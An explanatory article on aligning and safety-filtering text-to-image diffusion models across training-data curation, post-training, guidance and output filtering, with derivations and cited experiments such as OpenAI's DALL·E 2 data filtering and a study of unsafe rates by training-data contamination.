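# Aligning diffusion models across training data, training and output filtering

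## What are the stages of a diffusion pipeline, and what would it mean to align them together?

A diffusion model is a machine-learning model that generates data, most often images, by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Stable Diffusion, DALL·E and Imagen are well-known examples that generate images from a text description, called the prompt. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* that developers typically train such models to match broad internet data, and that a good match does not guarantee images people would call desirable or safe. They use "alignment" to mean changing a model so that its outputs fit stated human preferences or values. For images, that covers following the prompt, looking good and staying within a content policy. Safety is the part of alignment that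 concerns harm.

Developers can try to align a diffusion model by choosing its training images, changing how it trains, steering it while it generates, and checking both the prompt and the finished picture. Researchers have mostly studied these measures separately. The question is whether one framework with one aim can cover them all, and whether it would work better than separate safeguards.

### How a diffusion model works

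Training uses millions or billions of captioned images. The procedure damages each image with noise, and a neural network learns to repair it. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, a survey of threats and defences, write one step of the damage as

$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\left(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\right)$$

where $x_{t-1}$ is the image before the step, $x_t$ the image after it, and $\beta_t$ a small number that the designers fix in advance. In words: shrink every value a little, then add a little bell-curve noise. With $\beta_t = 0.01$ the step keeps about 99.5% of each value and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. After enough steps nothing recognisable remains.

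Generation runs this process backwards, and the backward step is what the network has to learn. Stable Diffusion and other latent diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, the latent, because that takes less computation. For a noisy latent $z_t$, a caption $y$ and a text encoder $\tau$ (the network that turns words into numbers), training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

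Here $\epsilon$ is the noise the procedure added, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of it from the noisy latent, the step number $t$ and the encoded caption. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$, the numbers inside the network, to bring the estimate closer to $\epsilon$.

The formula has no term for policy, so an image that breaks every rule of the eventual product counts as much as any other image. Developers have to apply those rules by choosing the training images, changing the model later, or adding other systems around it.

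In Stable Diffusion the text encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. Its weights stay frozen while the denoising network learns. CLIP turns the prompt into vectors, which enter the denoising network through cross-attention, $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$. The queries $Q$ come from the partly denoised image, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text, and $d$ is a scaling constant. The softmax gives each region of the image a set of weights over the words, so a region becoming sky can draw mostly on "sky". *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi et al., 2025) notes that unsafe associations in the text vectors, or biased correlations in the training data, can lead to an unsafe image even from a harmless prompt.

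To make a picture, the system starts with random noise, uses the network to estimate how much of it to remove, removes some, and repeats. A decoder then expands the finished latent into pixels. New noise gives a new picture, so the same prompt can produce an acceptable image on one run and an unacceptable one on the next. Researchers therefore measure safeguards by an unsafe rate, the share of images generated from a specified set of prompts that a given classifier or human rater labels unsafe. Flow-matching models, which learn a direction from noise to image, belong to the same family and go through the same stages.

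### One request, followed through the system

A user of a hosted service that allows swimwear but forbids nudity might ask for "bathers on a beach, in the style of an old oil painting". The request is innocent, but the image could still contain nudity because many old paintings of bathers show nudes.

Much of the outcome depends on decisions the developer made much earlier. Data curation means choosing, removing or reweighting training examples. Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute Releases Its First Synthetic Content Guidance Report*, a law firm's summary of guidance from the US standards institute NIST, describes several ways to do it: running safety classifiers over the dataset, dropping websites known to host unwanted material, or training only on vetted images such as licensed stock photographs. Pre-training, the first and largest round of training, then applies the loss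 above to the curated data.

Post-training covers all later training that changes the model's behaviour. A developer may fine-tune the model on a smaller set of chosen pictures, train it to favour outputs that people or a scoring model prefer (preference optimisation), or alter it so it no longer produces a chosen concept (concept erasure). Alam and colleagues sort safety methods by the part of the model they act on. Some alter the encoded prompt before it reaches the denoising network, some weaken the attention between words and image, and others update the weights so the change persists across prompts.

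When the request arrives, a prompt filter, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, labels "bathers" safe and lets it pass. During generation, guidance can push each denoising step away from nudity without changing the weights. An output filter then classifies the finished picture, and the service shows or withholds it. Withholding a bathing scene that the service's own policy allows is called over-blocking.

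| Point of intervention | Information available there | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Images and captions; no user's prompt yet | The developer, and whoever compiles or hosts the dataset |
| Pre-training | The curated images and captions, and the weights | The developer |
| Post-training | The weights, trial prompts and the model's own pictures, often with ratings | The developer; with open weights, anyone who downloads the model |
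| Prompt filter | The prompt | Whoever runs the service |
| Guidance | The prompt, the half-finished image and the weights | Whoever runs the model |
| Output filter | The finished image, sometimes with the prompt | Whoever runs the service |

Other researchers use similar categories. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) sorts current strategies into training-data filtering, fine-tuning, guidance during generation and filtering afterwards. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) has similar headings, and adds that safety is less well studied in autoregressive generators, which build an image one piece at a time.

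None of these points provides all the information a policy might need. A prompt filter runs before any picture exists, while an output filter can check the picture only after the system has done the computation to generate it. Curation usually inspects examples one at a time, but a trained model combines what it has learned from many of them. In the most serious case, described in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), guidance from the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, some models can combine adult sexual content with ordinary depictions of children, so removing known abuse material from a dataset does not by itself remove the danger.

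A filter that judges one picture at a time can't detect unfairness that appears only across many pictures. If ninety-five of a hundred pictures of "a doctor" show men, for example, no individual picture is at fault. Wei and colleagues describe a fine-tuning method that shifts the overall distribution of generated images towards a target the user specifies.

Control over these stages is just as uneven. Thorn separates AI developers, who build models, from AI providers, who host their own models or other people's. A company that does both controls nearly every stage in the table. A third-party host receives the model after its data has been chosen and its pre-training is finished. If the developer publishes the trained parameters (open weights), users control every stage from post-training onward. Wei and colleagues observe that prompt filters and safety checkers don't change the weights, so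 anyone who runs the model privately can leave them out. Only the protections built into the weights remain, and Alam and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless pictures often weakens those too.

### What "unified" can mean

People who ask for a unified approach to this pipeline may want quite different things.

One way to align the stages is to give them a shared policy, a written document setting out what the system may and may not produce. The team that curates the data, the raters who compare pictures and the engineers who set the filters' thresholds all apply it. Their methods can otherwise differ completely. Without such a document, a curation team might strip out classical nudes that the product's rules allow, and nobody would notice until users complained.

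A shared objective is a stricter requirement, under which one mathematical quantity defines the ideal system and each stage is an approximate way of reaching it. Lamba and colleagues give the usual starting point, in which a base model learns the distribution $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ of images $x$ given a prompt $c$, and alignment adjusts $\theta$ so that the images also score well on a reward $R(x,c)$. Their formula concerns the model's weights. A version for the whole pipeline would have to derive the data selection and the filters from the same reward, and whether such a formula can be written down is a mathematical question.

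In the remaining sense, aligning the stages together means judging them by a shared test. The developer evaluates the system's final output and gives each stage effort in proportion to its contribution to that result. The stages may use unrelated techniques, but they share limits on money, computing time, lost image quality and over-blocking. If curation and post-training already keep nudity out of nearly all beach scenes, a guidance method that slows every request may not be worth the delay, and only a test of the complete system can show whether it is. The test has to count refusals and image quality along with unsafe images, because otherwise a service that blocks everything would score best.

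A developer can have one of these without the others. For example, a company may hold every team to the same policy but never measure the complete system, or it may optimise an objective without checking its reward model against the policy.

### Who has asked for it, and in which sense

Calls for a shared policy have advanced furthest outside research. Thorn wants companies to prioritize child safety throughout development, deployment and maintenance, whether they release their models openly or keep them closed. Polgar (2024), in *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*, names ten companies that committed to these principles, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. The principles apply the same aim at every stage, but they address only one family of harms.

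Wei and colleagues also come close to a shared policy when they advise developers to define "safe" behaviour explicitly before development begins and to list the harms they mean to prevent. The survey briefly proposes combining defences in data, training, inference and post-processing, but only to protect privacy by preventing models from leaking their training data. It gives no method for dividing the work among the stages.

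Lamba and colleagues list "unified frameworks for multi-objective diffusion model alignment" as their first priority for future work. They want to unify the goals of prompt accuracy, aesthetics and safety in one model. Most existing methods, they write, optimise one reward at a time or add several into a single sum. With a sum, the model can accept small errors in following the prompt in exchange for a higher aesthetics score, while training on the goals one after another risks losing the earlier gains. They suggest plotting the frontier along which improving one goal worsens another, or training the model with an adjustable control for strictness.

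That would be a shared objective for post-training, which is much narrower than one for the whole pipeline. Prompt and output filters often stay outside the model, and the survey calls bringing them into the model's training "non-trivial". It also notes that safety involves hard constraints on content that must never appear, and a weighted sum of scores handles those badly because a high enough score for beauty can outweigh a violation. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), another survey, also covers only matching human intentions and preferences.

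For the shared test there is a partial working example. SPQR, the benchmark of Alam and colleagues, scores a model on safety, prompt adherence, image quality and robustness, where robustness means how well the safety survives fine-tuning on harmless data. It combines the four by their harmonic mean:

$$\mathrm{SPQR} = \frac{4}{\frac{1}{S}+\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{R}}$$

The harmonic mean penalizes uneven scores, so a method with 0.9 on three axes and 0.3 on robustness gets 0.6, where an ordinary average would give 0.75. Developers can also reweight the axes to suit a particular product. But the benchmark compares ways of making the model itself safer, with the sampler and guidance strength held fixed, so developers can't use it to decide whether to work next on the training data or the output filter.

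*No Safe Dose* (2026) comes closest to advising on the whole pipeline. Based on experiments on training data, it recommends a layered strategy: filter unsafe training content, replace the standard text encoder with a safety-aligned one, treat post-training as a stage that can erode the benefit, and put the remaining safety effort into defences against adversarial prompts. Like a shared test, this strategy directs effort to wherever risk remains. But it does not include an output filter, and the paper leaves the interaction between data curation and preference-based post-training to future work.

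Newer systems join some of the stages. *InGuard* (2026) grades each prompt by risk and then blocks it, steers it towards a safe image that keeps the user's intent, or lets it through while a detector checks the latent during denoising. This combines prompt filtering, guidance and a form of output checking without changing the base model. Designers of single-stage methods also tend to expect them to be used alongside others. *SafeEditor* (2025) presents its method, which repairs unsafe images after generation, as a module to combine with safer training or inference, and *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) describes its guidance method as one practical layer.

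Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no system that optimises a single objective from the training data through to the output filter. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a company could run one without publishing it.

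## Can one objective be written for every stage?

In theory, one objective can be written for every stage if its rules apply to one image at a time. One formula defines the ideal mix of outputs for each prompt. Filtered training data, reward-based post-training, guidance and output filtering would all produce that mix if every model and classifier were perfect. But the formula doesn't define a mix for a prompt that has no safe image, and it doesn't cover rules about groups of images, such as demographic balance.

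### The target distribution

Start with a base model that produces image $x$ for prompt $c$ with probability $p(x\mid c)$, and a reward $r(x,c)$ that scores how well the image meets the policy. A model trained for reward alone would do best by producing its highest-scoring picture every time. Developers therefore usually subtract a charge for departing from the base model, and look for the distribution $q$ that maximises

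$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[r(x,c)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c)}\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions match and grows as $q$ gives more probability to images that are rare under $p$. The positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

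Because $r$ equals $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, both terms fit under one logarithm. Define

$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{p(x\mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}}{Z(c)},\qquad Z(c)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[e^{r(x,c)/\beta}\right]$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective then becomes

$$-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p^*)+\beta\log Z(c)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $q$. The first is at most zero, and equals zero only when $q=p^*$, so $p^*$ is the solution. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers who train language models on human feedback already use this result.

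The formula multiplies each image's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose a base model makes sharp and blurred pictures equally often, and the reward is 1 for sharp and 0 for blurred. About 73% of pictures drawn from the target distribution are then sharp with $\beta=1$, and about 98% with $\beta=0.25$.

KL divergence is one way to measure closeness to the base model. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) point out in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* that no distance is standard here, and that using a different one changes both the target distribution and the computational problem. Two teams could both promise to stay close to the base model and still train towards different distributions because they measure closeness differently.

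A safety rule is simpler than a graded score because the reward takes only two values, zero for safe images and minus infinity for unsafe ones. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is then 1 or 0, so $\beta$ has no effect, and $Z(c)$ is the share of the prompt's images that are safe. The target is the base distribution with the unsafe images removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. For the prompt about bathers in the style of an old oil painting, the target contains no nudes and keeps every acceptable beach scene, each as likely relative to the others as before.

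### How four measures reach it

Filtering the training data applies the formula before the model is trained. Deleting the unsafe images for a given caption restricts that caption's image distribution to safe images. A model that fit the filtered data perfectly during pre-training would therefore reproduce the target. For a graded reward, the developer would keep every image but multiply its training loss by $e^{r/\beta}$.

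Post-training can maximise the objective directly. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (2026) does this one denoising step at a time. It multiplies the pre-trained model's probability for each step by the exponential of the reward, then shows that fitting a new model to the result gives back the same "reward minus $\beta$ times divergence" objective. The optimiser can't use a penalty of minus infinity, so in practice developers use a large finite one.

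Guidance reaches the target without changing the weights. Let $h_t(x_t,c)$ be the probability that a half-finished picture $x_t$ will turn out safe. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of half-finished pictures that lead to safe results:

$$p_t(x_t\mid c,\text{safe})=\frac{p_t(x_t\mid c)\,h_t(x_t,c)}{Z(c)}$$

Take logarithms and then the gradient, the direction in $x_t$ in which a quantity rises fastest. $Z(c)$ doesn't vary with $x_t$, so it disappears:

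$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t\mid c,\text{safe})=\nabla\log p_t(x_t\mid c)+\nabla\log h_t(x_t,c)$$

The denoising network already supplies the first term on the right, because its noise estimate is that gradient multiplied by a known negative factor. Guidance adds the second term at every step.

Jaiswal and Farooque (2026) show in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* how to learn $h_t$ from yes-or-no labels on finished images. They add noise to labelled images and train a small network to predict the label from the noisy version. The prediction with the lowest squared error is exactly the required probability. They also show that the added term points from the average of all the images that could emerge from $x_t$ towards the average of those that pass. They tested general yes-or-no rules, but *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) applies the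 same identity to text-to-image safety with an existing safety classifier, such as a nudity detector.

An output filter that discards unsafe images and draws again needs the least mathematics. It shows a safe image $x$ if that image comes up on the first draw, or on the second after one unsafe draw, and so on. The probabilities add up to

$$p(x\mid c)\left[1+(1-Z)+(1-Z)^2+\dots\right]=\frac{p(x\mid c)}{Z(c)}$$

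which is the target again. A prompt filter can't change the mix of images at all. In the terms of this formula, it estimates whether $Z(c)$ is high enough for the request to be worth serving.

Applying the same objective at two stages strengthens the effect of a graded reward but not of an all-or-nothing rule. If the first stage removes every unsafe image, a second stage with the same rule changes nothing. But weighting the training data by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then post-training with the same reward and the same $\beta$ gives a combined weight of $e^{2r/\beta}$, as if the developer had halved $\beta$. A team that tunes each stage separately for attractive pictures would therefore push the whole system further than it would expect from either stage's settings.

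### When safe images are rare or absent

How hard the target is to reach depends on $Z(c)$. If 80% of the base model's images for a bathing prompt are safe, discarding the rest takes an average of $1/0.8=1.25$ samples per safe image. If only 1% are safe for another prompt, it takes an average of 100. A service that stops after four attempts would return a safe image 99.8% of the time for the bathing prompt and about 4% of the time for the other.

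Guidance can take much less computing time than discarding when few of a model's images meet a rule. On small photographs, Jaiswal and Farooque set a rule about the amount of red that only 1.7% of the model's images passed. Discarding needed about 59 samples per accepted image. With guidance, between 95.5% and 99.0% of images passed, and each passing image took 53 to 55 times less computing time. The result was weaker on a full text-to-image model. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a rule that images be greyscale, guidance raised the pass rate from 7.2% to 60.0%. That is a large gain, but four in ten guided images still broke the rule, so guidance alone would not have enforced a ban.

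The size of the correction helps to explain why rare cases are hard. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) adapts an image method called the Safe Denoiser to models that generate text by gradually filling in masked words. The method moves the model's current estimate of the finished result away from the average of the unsafe possibilities. The exact strength of this correction equals the odds that the result will be unsafe. At the start of generation, when the noisy input contains no information about the result, those odds are 0.25 for a prompt whose outputs are safe 80% of the time and 99 for one whose outputs are safe 1% of the time. Any error in the estimated average is multiplied by the same odds.

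Computing the exact strength would require going through all the safe training data at every step, so Yusuf and colleagues replace it with a tuned constant and a measure of closeness to a sample of unsafe examples. They recommend retraining when the amount of unsafe material is comparable to the amount of safe material.

A finite penalty in post-training has a similar weakness. Suppose it multiplies the probability of every unsafe image by 0.01. If 80% of the images for a prompt were safe before the penalty, about 0.25% of the target distribution is unsafe. If only 1% were safe, almost half of the target is still unsafe. A developer who chose the penalty by testing ordinary requests would think it was large enough.

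At $Z(c)=0$ the formula divides zero by zero, and the four measures no longer lead to the same place.

| Measure | What happens when a prompt has no safe image |
|---|---|
| Training on filtered data | The model has no examples to learn from and extrapolates from other captions |
| Post-training with a finite penalty | Every image has the same penalty, which cancels out, so the target is the unchanged base model |
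| Guidance | The probability of safety is zero everywhere, so it has no slope and gives no direction |
| Discarding and drawing again | No draw ever passes, so the service has to refuse |

These prompts request the content the policy forbids, so the equivalence fails where it matters most. Only the filter gives a sensible result for them. Extrapolation can produce a harmless image, but it can also combine permitted material into a forbidden one, which is the danger Thorn described. Tests of filtered models still find unsafe images.

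One fix would be to treat a refusal as another possible output with a small base probability, say 0.1%. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the target probability of refusal would then be about 0.1% for the 80% prompt, 9% for the 1% prompt, and 100% for any prompt with no safe output. But the training data would also need examples of refusals, and ordinary curation only removes images.

### Imperfect models and classifiers

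The derivation assumes that a model can fit any distribution perfectly. With a real model, filtered training leads towards the safe part of the data, while an output filter keeps the safe part of what the model generates. In a test by Jaiswal and Farooque, faster sampling changed the distribution that the filter and the guidance had to work on. When they cut the number of denoising steps from 1,000 to 100, the share of images that passed an easier version of their red-pixel rule rose from 31.5% to 46.0%. A predictor of $h_t$ trained on real images was then well calibrated on noisy real images, with an average error of 0.049, but not on the model's own partly denoised images, where the error was 0.155. Guidance still worked, with 99.5% of images passing.

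The reward is also approximate, and each stage needs something different from it. An output filter needs a correct label for a finished image, while guidance needs the slope of the classifier's probability on a noisy one. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) gives an example of a classifier with a small error whose slope still points in badly wrong directions. The paper proves that low error does give reliable guidance if the classifier is also smooth enough. So a developer can't assume that a classifier that performs well as an output filter will steer generation equally well.

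Small departures from the exact formula can also make guidance less effective. The guidance term divides by $h_t$, which makes the push stronger for pictures that are likely to fail. Several existing methods instead rescale every push to a fixed size. When Jaiswal and Farooque kept the average push the same but applied it equally to every picture, the proportion that passed fell from above 98% to about 80%, a drop of 17.0 to 18.5 percentage points. They found this on small photographs and don't claim it for latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion.

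### Rules about sets of images

Demographic balance needs a different kind of objective, because the right reward for an image depends on the model's whole distribution for that prompt, which can't be determined from a single image. If 95% of a model's pictures of a doctor show men, a reward could even out the numbers by giving each picture of a woman nineteen times as much weight, which takes a bonus of $\beta\log 19$, or about $2.9\beta$. If the same bonus were applied to a profession that the model already shows evenly, 95% of the pictures would show women.

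Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro (2024), in *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, put the requirement on the distribution itself. Let $q$ now be the distribution of the original data, and let $q^1,\dots,q^m$ be reference distributions, such as the images of each under-represented group. They train a model $p$ to solve

$$\min_p\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^i\,\|\,p)\le b_i\ \text{ for every } i$$

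In words: match the data as well as possible, but don't represent any of the groups worse than a set limit $b_i$. They prove that the best model is the one that fits a mixture of the datasets,

$$\frac{q+\sum_i\lambda_i q^i}{1+\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

where each weight $\lambda_i$ is zero or more. The constrained problem therefore has the same solution as ordinary training on reweighted data. In the example of the doctors, adding the pictures of women with a weight of 0.9 makes the mixture half women and half men.

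The algorithm finds the weights, so the developer doesn't have to guess them. It trains a model, checks how badly the model violates each constraint, raises the weights of the groups that fall short, and repeats. This joins data curation to training, because the trained model's errors determine the next mix of data.

In tests on handwritten digits, celebrity faces and ten classes of everyday photographs, the constrained models produced the under-represented classes more often, and image quality improved. On the faces, where the data was 58% female and 42% male, the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, fell from 19.6 to 11.6. None of the tests involved text prompts, which Khalafi and colleagues leave to future work. They also derive an upper bound on the gap between the trained model and the ideal mixture. The bound is larger when the network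 has less capacity or makes larger errors in estimating noise.

The later *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) instead updates the weights during sampling, so the sampler can adjust as soon as a constraint is violated. A developer could use such constraints in training or generation, much as the safety target can be applied through either filtering or guidance.

However, the mixture can only add weight to the reference groups, so it can't replace the safety target. If 1% of the original data is unsafe, adding safe images with a weight of 0.9 reduces the unsafe share to about 0.5%, and no finite weight reduces it to zero. The safety formula multiplies probabilities, so it can remove content completely, but it can't balance a group unless the current proportions are known. A policy that forbids nudity and requires balanced pictures of doctors therefore needs both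 the safety formula and the mixture.

### Work that joins two stages

Ferbach and colleagues found a direct link between curating data and optimising preferences. Their example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge the one they like, and the enlarged pictures have gone into a public dataset called JourneyDB, from which later models may learn. To model this, they have the generator produce $K$ images, let a user pick one with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, and train the next model on the picks. When $K$ is very large, one round gives

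$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\left[e^{r}\right]}$$

This is the target from the start of the section with $\beta=1$. After $t$ rounds, the result equals reward-based post-training of the original model with $\beta=1/t$, even though nobody ran an explicit preference optimiser. The effect is milder when $K$, the number of choices, is small, because one round can raise an image's probability by at most a factor of $K$.

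Under this equivalence, $\beta$ shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue, which removes the penalty for moving away from the base model. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the distribution collapses onto the highest-reward images. They then retrained a model of small photographs for ten rounds, each time generating 50,000 images and keeping 2,500. When the reward favoured aeroplanes, the model ended up producing almost nothing else. In another run, the reward was a classifier's confidence in its own answer, whatever the class. The proportions of the ten classes still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A reward that scores each image separately can therefore create an imbalance as well as fail to fix one. Mixing real images back in kept the classes roughly even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

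That remedy depends on who does the curating. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data didn't protect a model from hostile curation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption that people's preferences stay fixed and analyses how they and the model change together. It identifies drifting preferences and a loss of diversity as the risks, and offers a method for choosing the real data and its share of the mix to steer the outcome.

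Other researchers have combined curation with post-training by choosing better preference data. An early example, *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), introduces FiFA, a method for selecting image pairs for preference optimisation. It favours pairs in which one image is clearly better according to a reward model, prompts that a language model rates as clear and harmless, and a varied set of prompts. Human raters preferred a Stable Diffusion XL model trained on less than 0.5% of a large public dataset, using under 1% of the computing time, 17% more than one trained on the full data. Compared with full-data training, the selection also cut harmful output on neutral prompts by more than half.

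FiFA has an explicit objective for its data, but part of that objective, the variety of prompts, depends on the whole selection. Finding the best subset was infeasible at that scale, so Yang and colleagues scored each prompt by its distance from similar prompts in the full dataset and kept the highest-scoring pairs. This shortcut is workable, but it replaces a rule about the whole set with a judgement of single items.

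In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) build preference pairs from colourful professional photographs instead of generating both images. A weaker model repaints the most noticeable part of each photograph, and the original is treated as the preferred version. Post-training first moves the model towards the real photographs and then applies preference optimisation to the pairs. With 512 pairs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium achieved results comparable to existing preference methods on automated measures. The curated photographs therefore define the goal for both steps of post-training. But that goal is visual quality, and a safety version would need pairs in which one image breaks the policy and the other does not.

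The word "unified" can also mean something much narrower. *Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026) unifies guidance methods that steer away from a collection of unsafe examples. It defines one measure of the current picture's distance from the collection and pushes the picture in the direction that increases that distance. With suitable settings, this reproduces the Safe Denoiser's push. It can also match the strength of another method, Shielded Diffusion, at a chosen distance from an unsafe example. The framework covers only sampling, so it gives no rule for selecting training data or setting an output filter.

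Even within guidance, Kim and colleagues' advice differs from what the exact formula implies. They prove that, for a fixed total amount of pushing, moving it earlier in generation strengthens their safety guarantee, and their experiments also favour early guidance. In the two cases that Jaiswal and Farooque measured, the average push peaked later, around the middle of the noise scale for one rule and nearer the start for the other. At the first step it was about a quarter of its peak strength, because heavy noise hides whether a picture will pass. The results don't strictly contradict each other, since Kim and colleagues tested nudity among other things, while the two measured rules concerned red and bright pixels. Kim and colleagues' proof also assumes that near the boundary of the unsafe region the push always points away from it.

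## How much does cleaning the training data achieve?

Training a model only on safe images doesn't guarantee that it will produce only safe images, because real models fall well short of fitting their data perfectly. In a controlled experiment in 2026, removing every training image that a classifier labelled unsafe lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 16.6% on prompts that mostly invited unsafe pictures. Filtering can also change who appears in the pictures, as OpenAI found in 2022 while preparing the data for its image generator DALL·E 2.

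### DALL·E 2 and the side effects of filtering

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed graphic violence and sexual content from hundreds of millions of captioned web images. Staff wrote a specification for each category, collected a few hundred examples of what did and didn't belong in it, and trained image classifiers on them. People then checked flagged images to correct false alarms. To find unsafe images the classifiers had missed, the team searched the dataset for images similar to known mistakes and had people label them.

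OpenAI set its filter thresholds to catch nearly all bad images, even if that meant losing many good ones. It reasoned that a developer can always train a model on new material later, but removing something the model has already learned is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images didn't break any rules.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and graphic content when asked for it, though OpenAI did not publish how often either model did so. The filtered model also produced fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew men almost exclusively. Filtering had skewed the training data in the same direction, cutting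 the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

OpenAI suggested two reasons why filtering reduced the share of women in its training data. Web images may show women in sexualised settings more often than men, and the classifiers used for filtering may have been biased. A better classifier would fix only the second problem. If women appear in a larger share of the unsafe images than of the safe ones, even a perfect filter will reduce their share of the remaining data.

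The company's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. The result is two-thirds cats, and doubling the training loss on every dog picture restores the balance. To do this without listing the affected groups by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, drawing equally from both, and set the weight to

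$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

An image to which the classifier assigns an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of $0.8/0.2=4$. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak, using a single linear layer on top of a small CLIP model. A classifier powerful enough to reproduce the filter exactly would give every surviving image the same weight and correct nothing. A weak one detects only that broad kinds of pictures, such as portraits of women, have become scarcer.

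After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values, and those of most other words OpenAI checked also moved back towards their original values. OpenAI acknowledged that caption words are a rough proxy for what a model draws. Reweighting also restores only the balance of the original data, in which CEOs were already mostly men.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation and hateful images, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

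Filters meant to improve quality can skew data too. Many public datasets keep an image only if CLIP scores it as a close match to its caption. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited this step on CommonPool, a research collection of 12.8 billion image–caption pairs. The filter discarded material related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and kept material from Western countries at higher rates. Some of the groups it removed at the highest rates were already scarce in the data. Many sexually explicit images also remained, even though CommonPool's compilers had already run a safety filter.

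Curation has worked best against the copying of training images, and safety filtering has produced no result as clear. OpenAI generated pictures for 50,000 prompts taken from the training captions and found a few hundred that reproduced the matching training image. All of the copied images had near-duplicates in the dataset. Removing near-duplicates cut the data by almost a quarter, and OpenAI found no copies when it repeated the search with a model trained on the rest. Human evaluators slightly preferred that model.

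### Seven datasets and one model

*No Safe Dose*, by Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, reports the unsafe rates missing from OpenAI's account. The team trained the same model on seven datasets that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images, and kept everything else fixed. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which supplied part of the computing and has a commercial interest in the subject because it makes the FLUX image models. The team has released its models, images and labels to researchers under a restricted licence, so others can check the results.

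The model was PRX, a flow-matching generator with 1.2 billion parameters and a frozen T5-Gemma text encoder. Its training images came from three public collections of AI-generated pictures, most of them made with FLUX. LlavaGuard, an image safety classifier, labelled all 7.94 million images safe or unsafe using nine categories, including nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm. It flagged about 96,000 (1.2%) as unsafe. The team removed these images to make a clean dataset and repeated them to make more heavily contaminated ones.

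Each finished model then generated 10,000 images from 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, with 1,000 for each category of harm. "Adversarial" is used broadly here, since many of these prompts reflect what real users type. A substantial portion came from websites such as Civitai, where people share prompts and models.

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe rate of the output |
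|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

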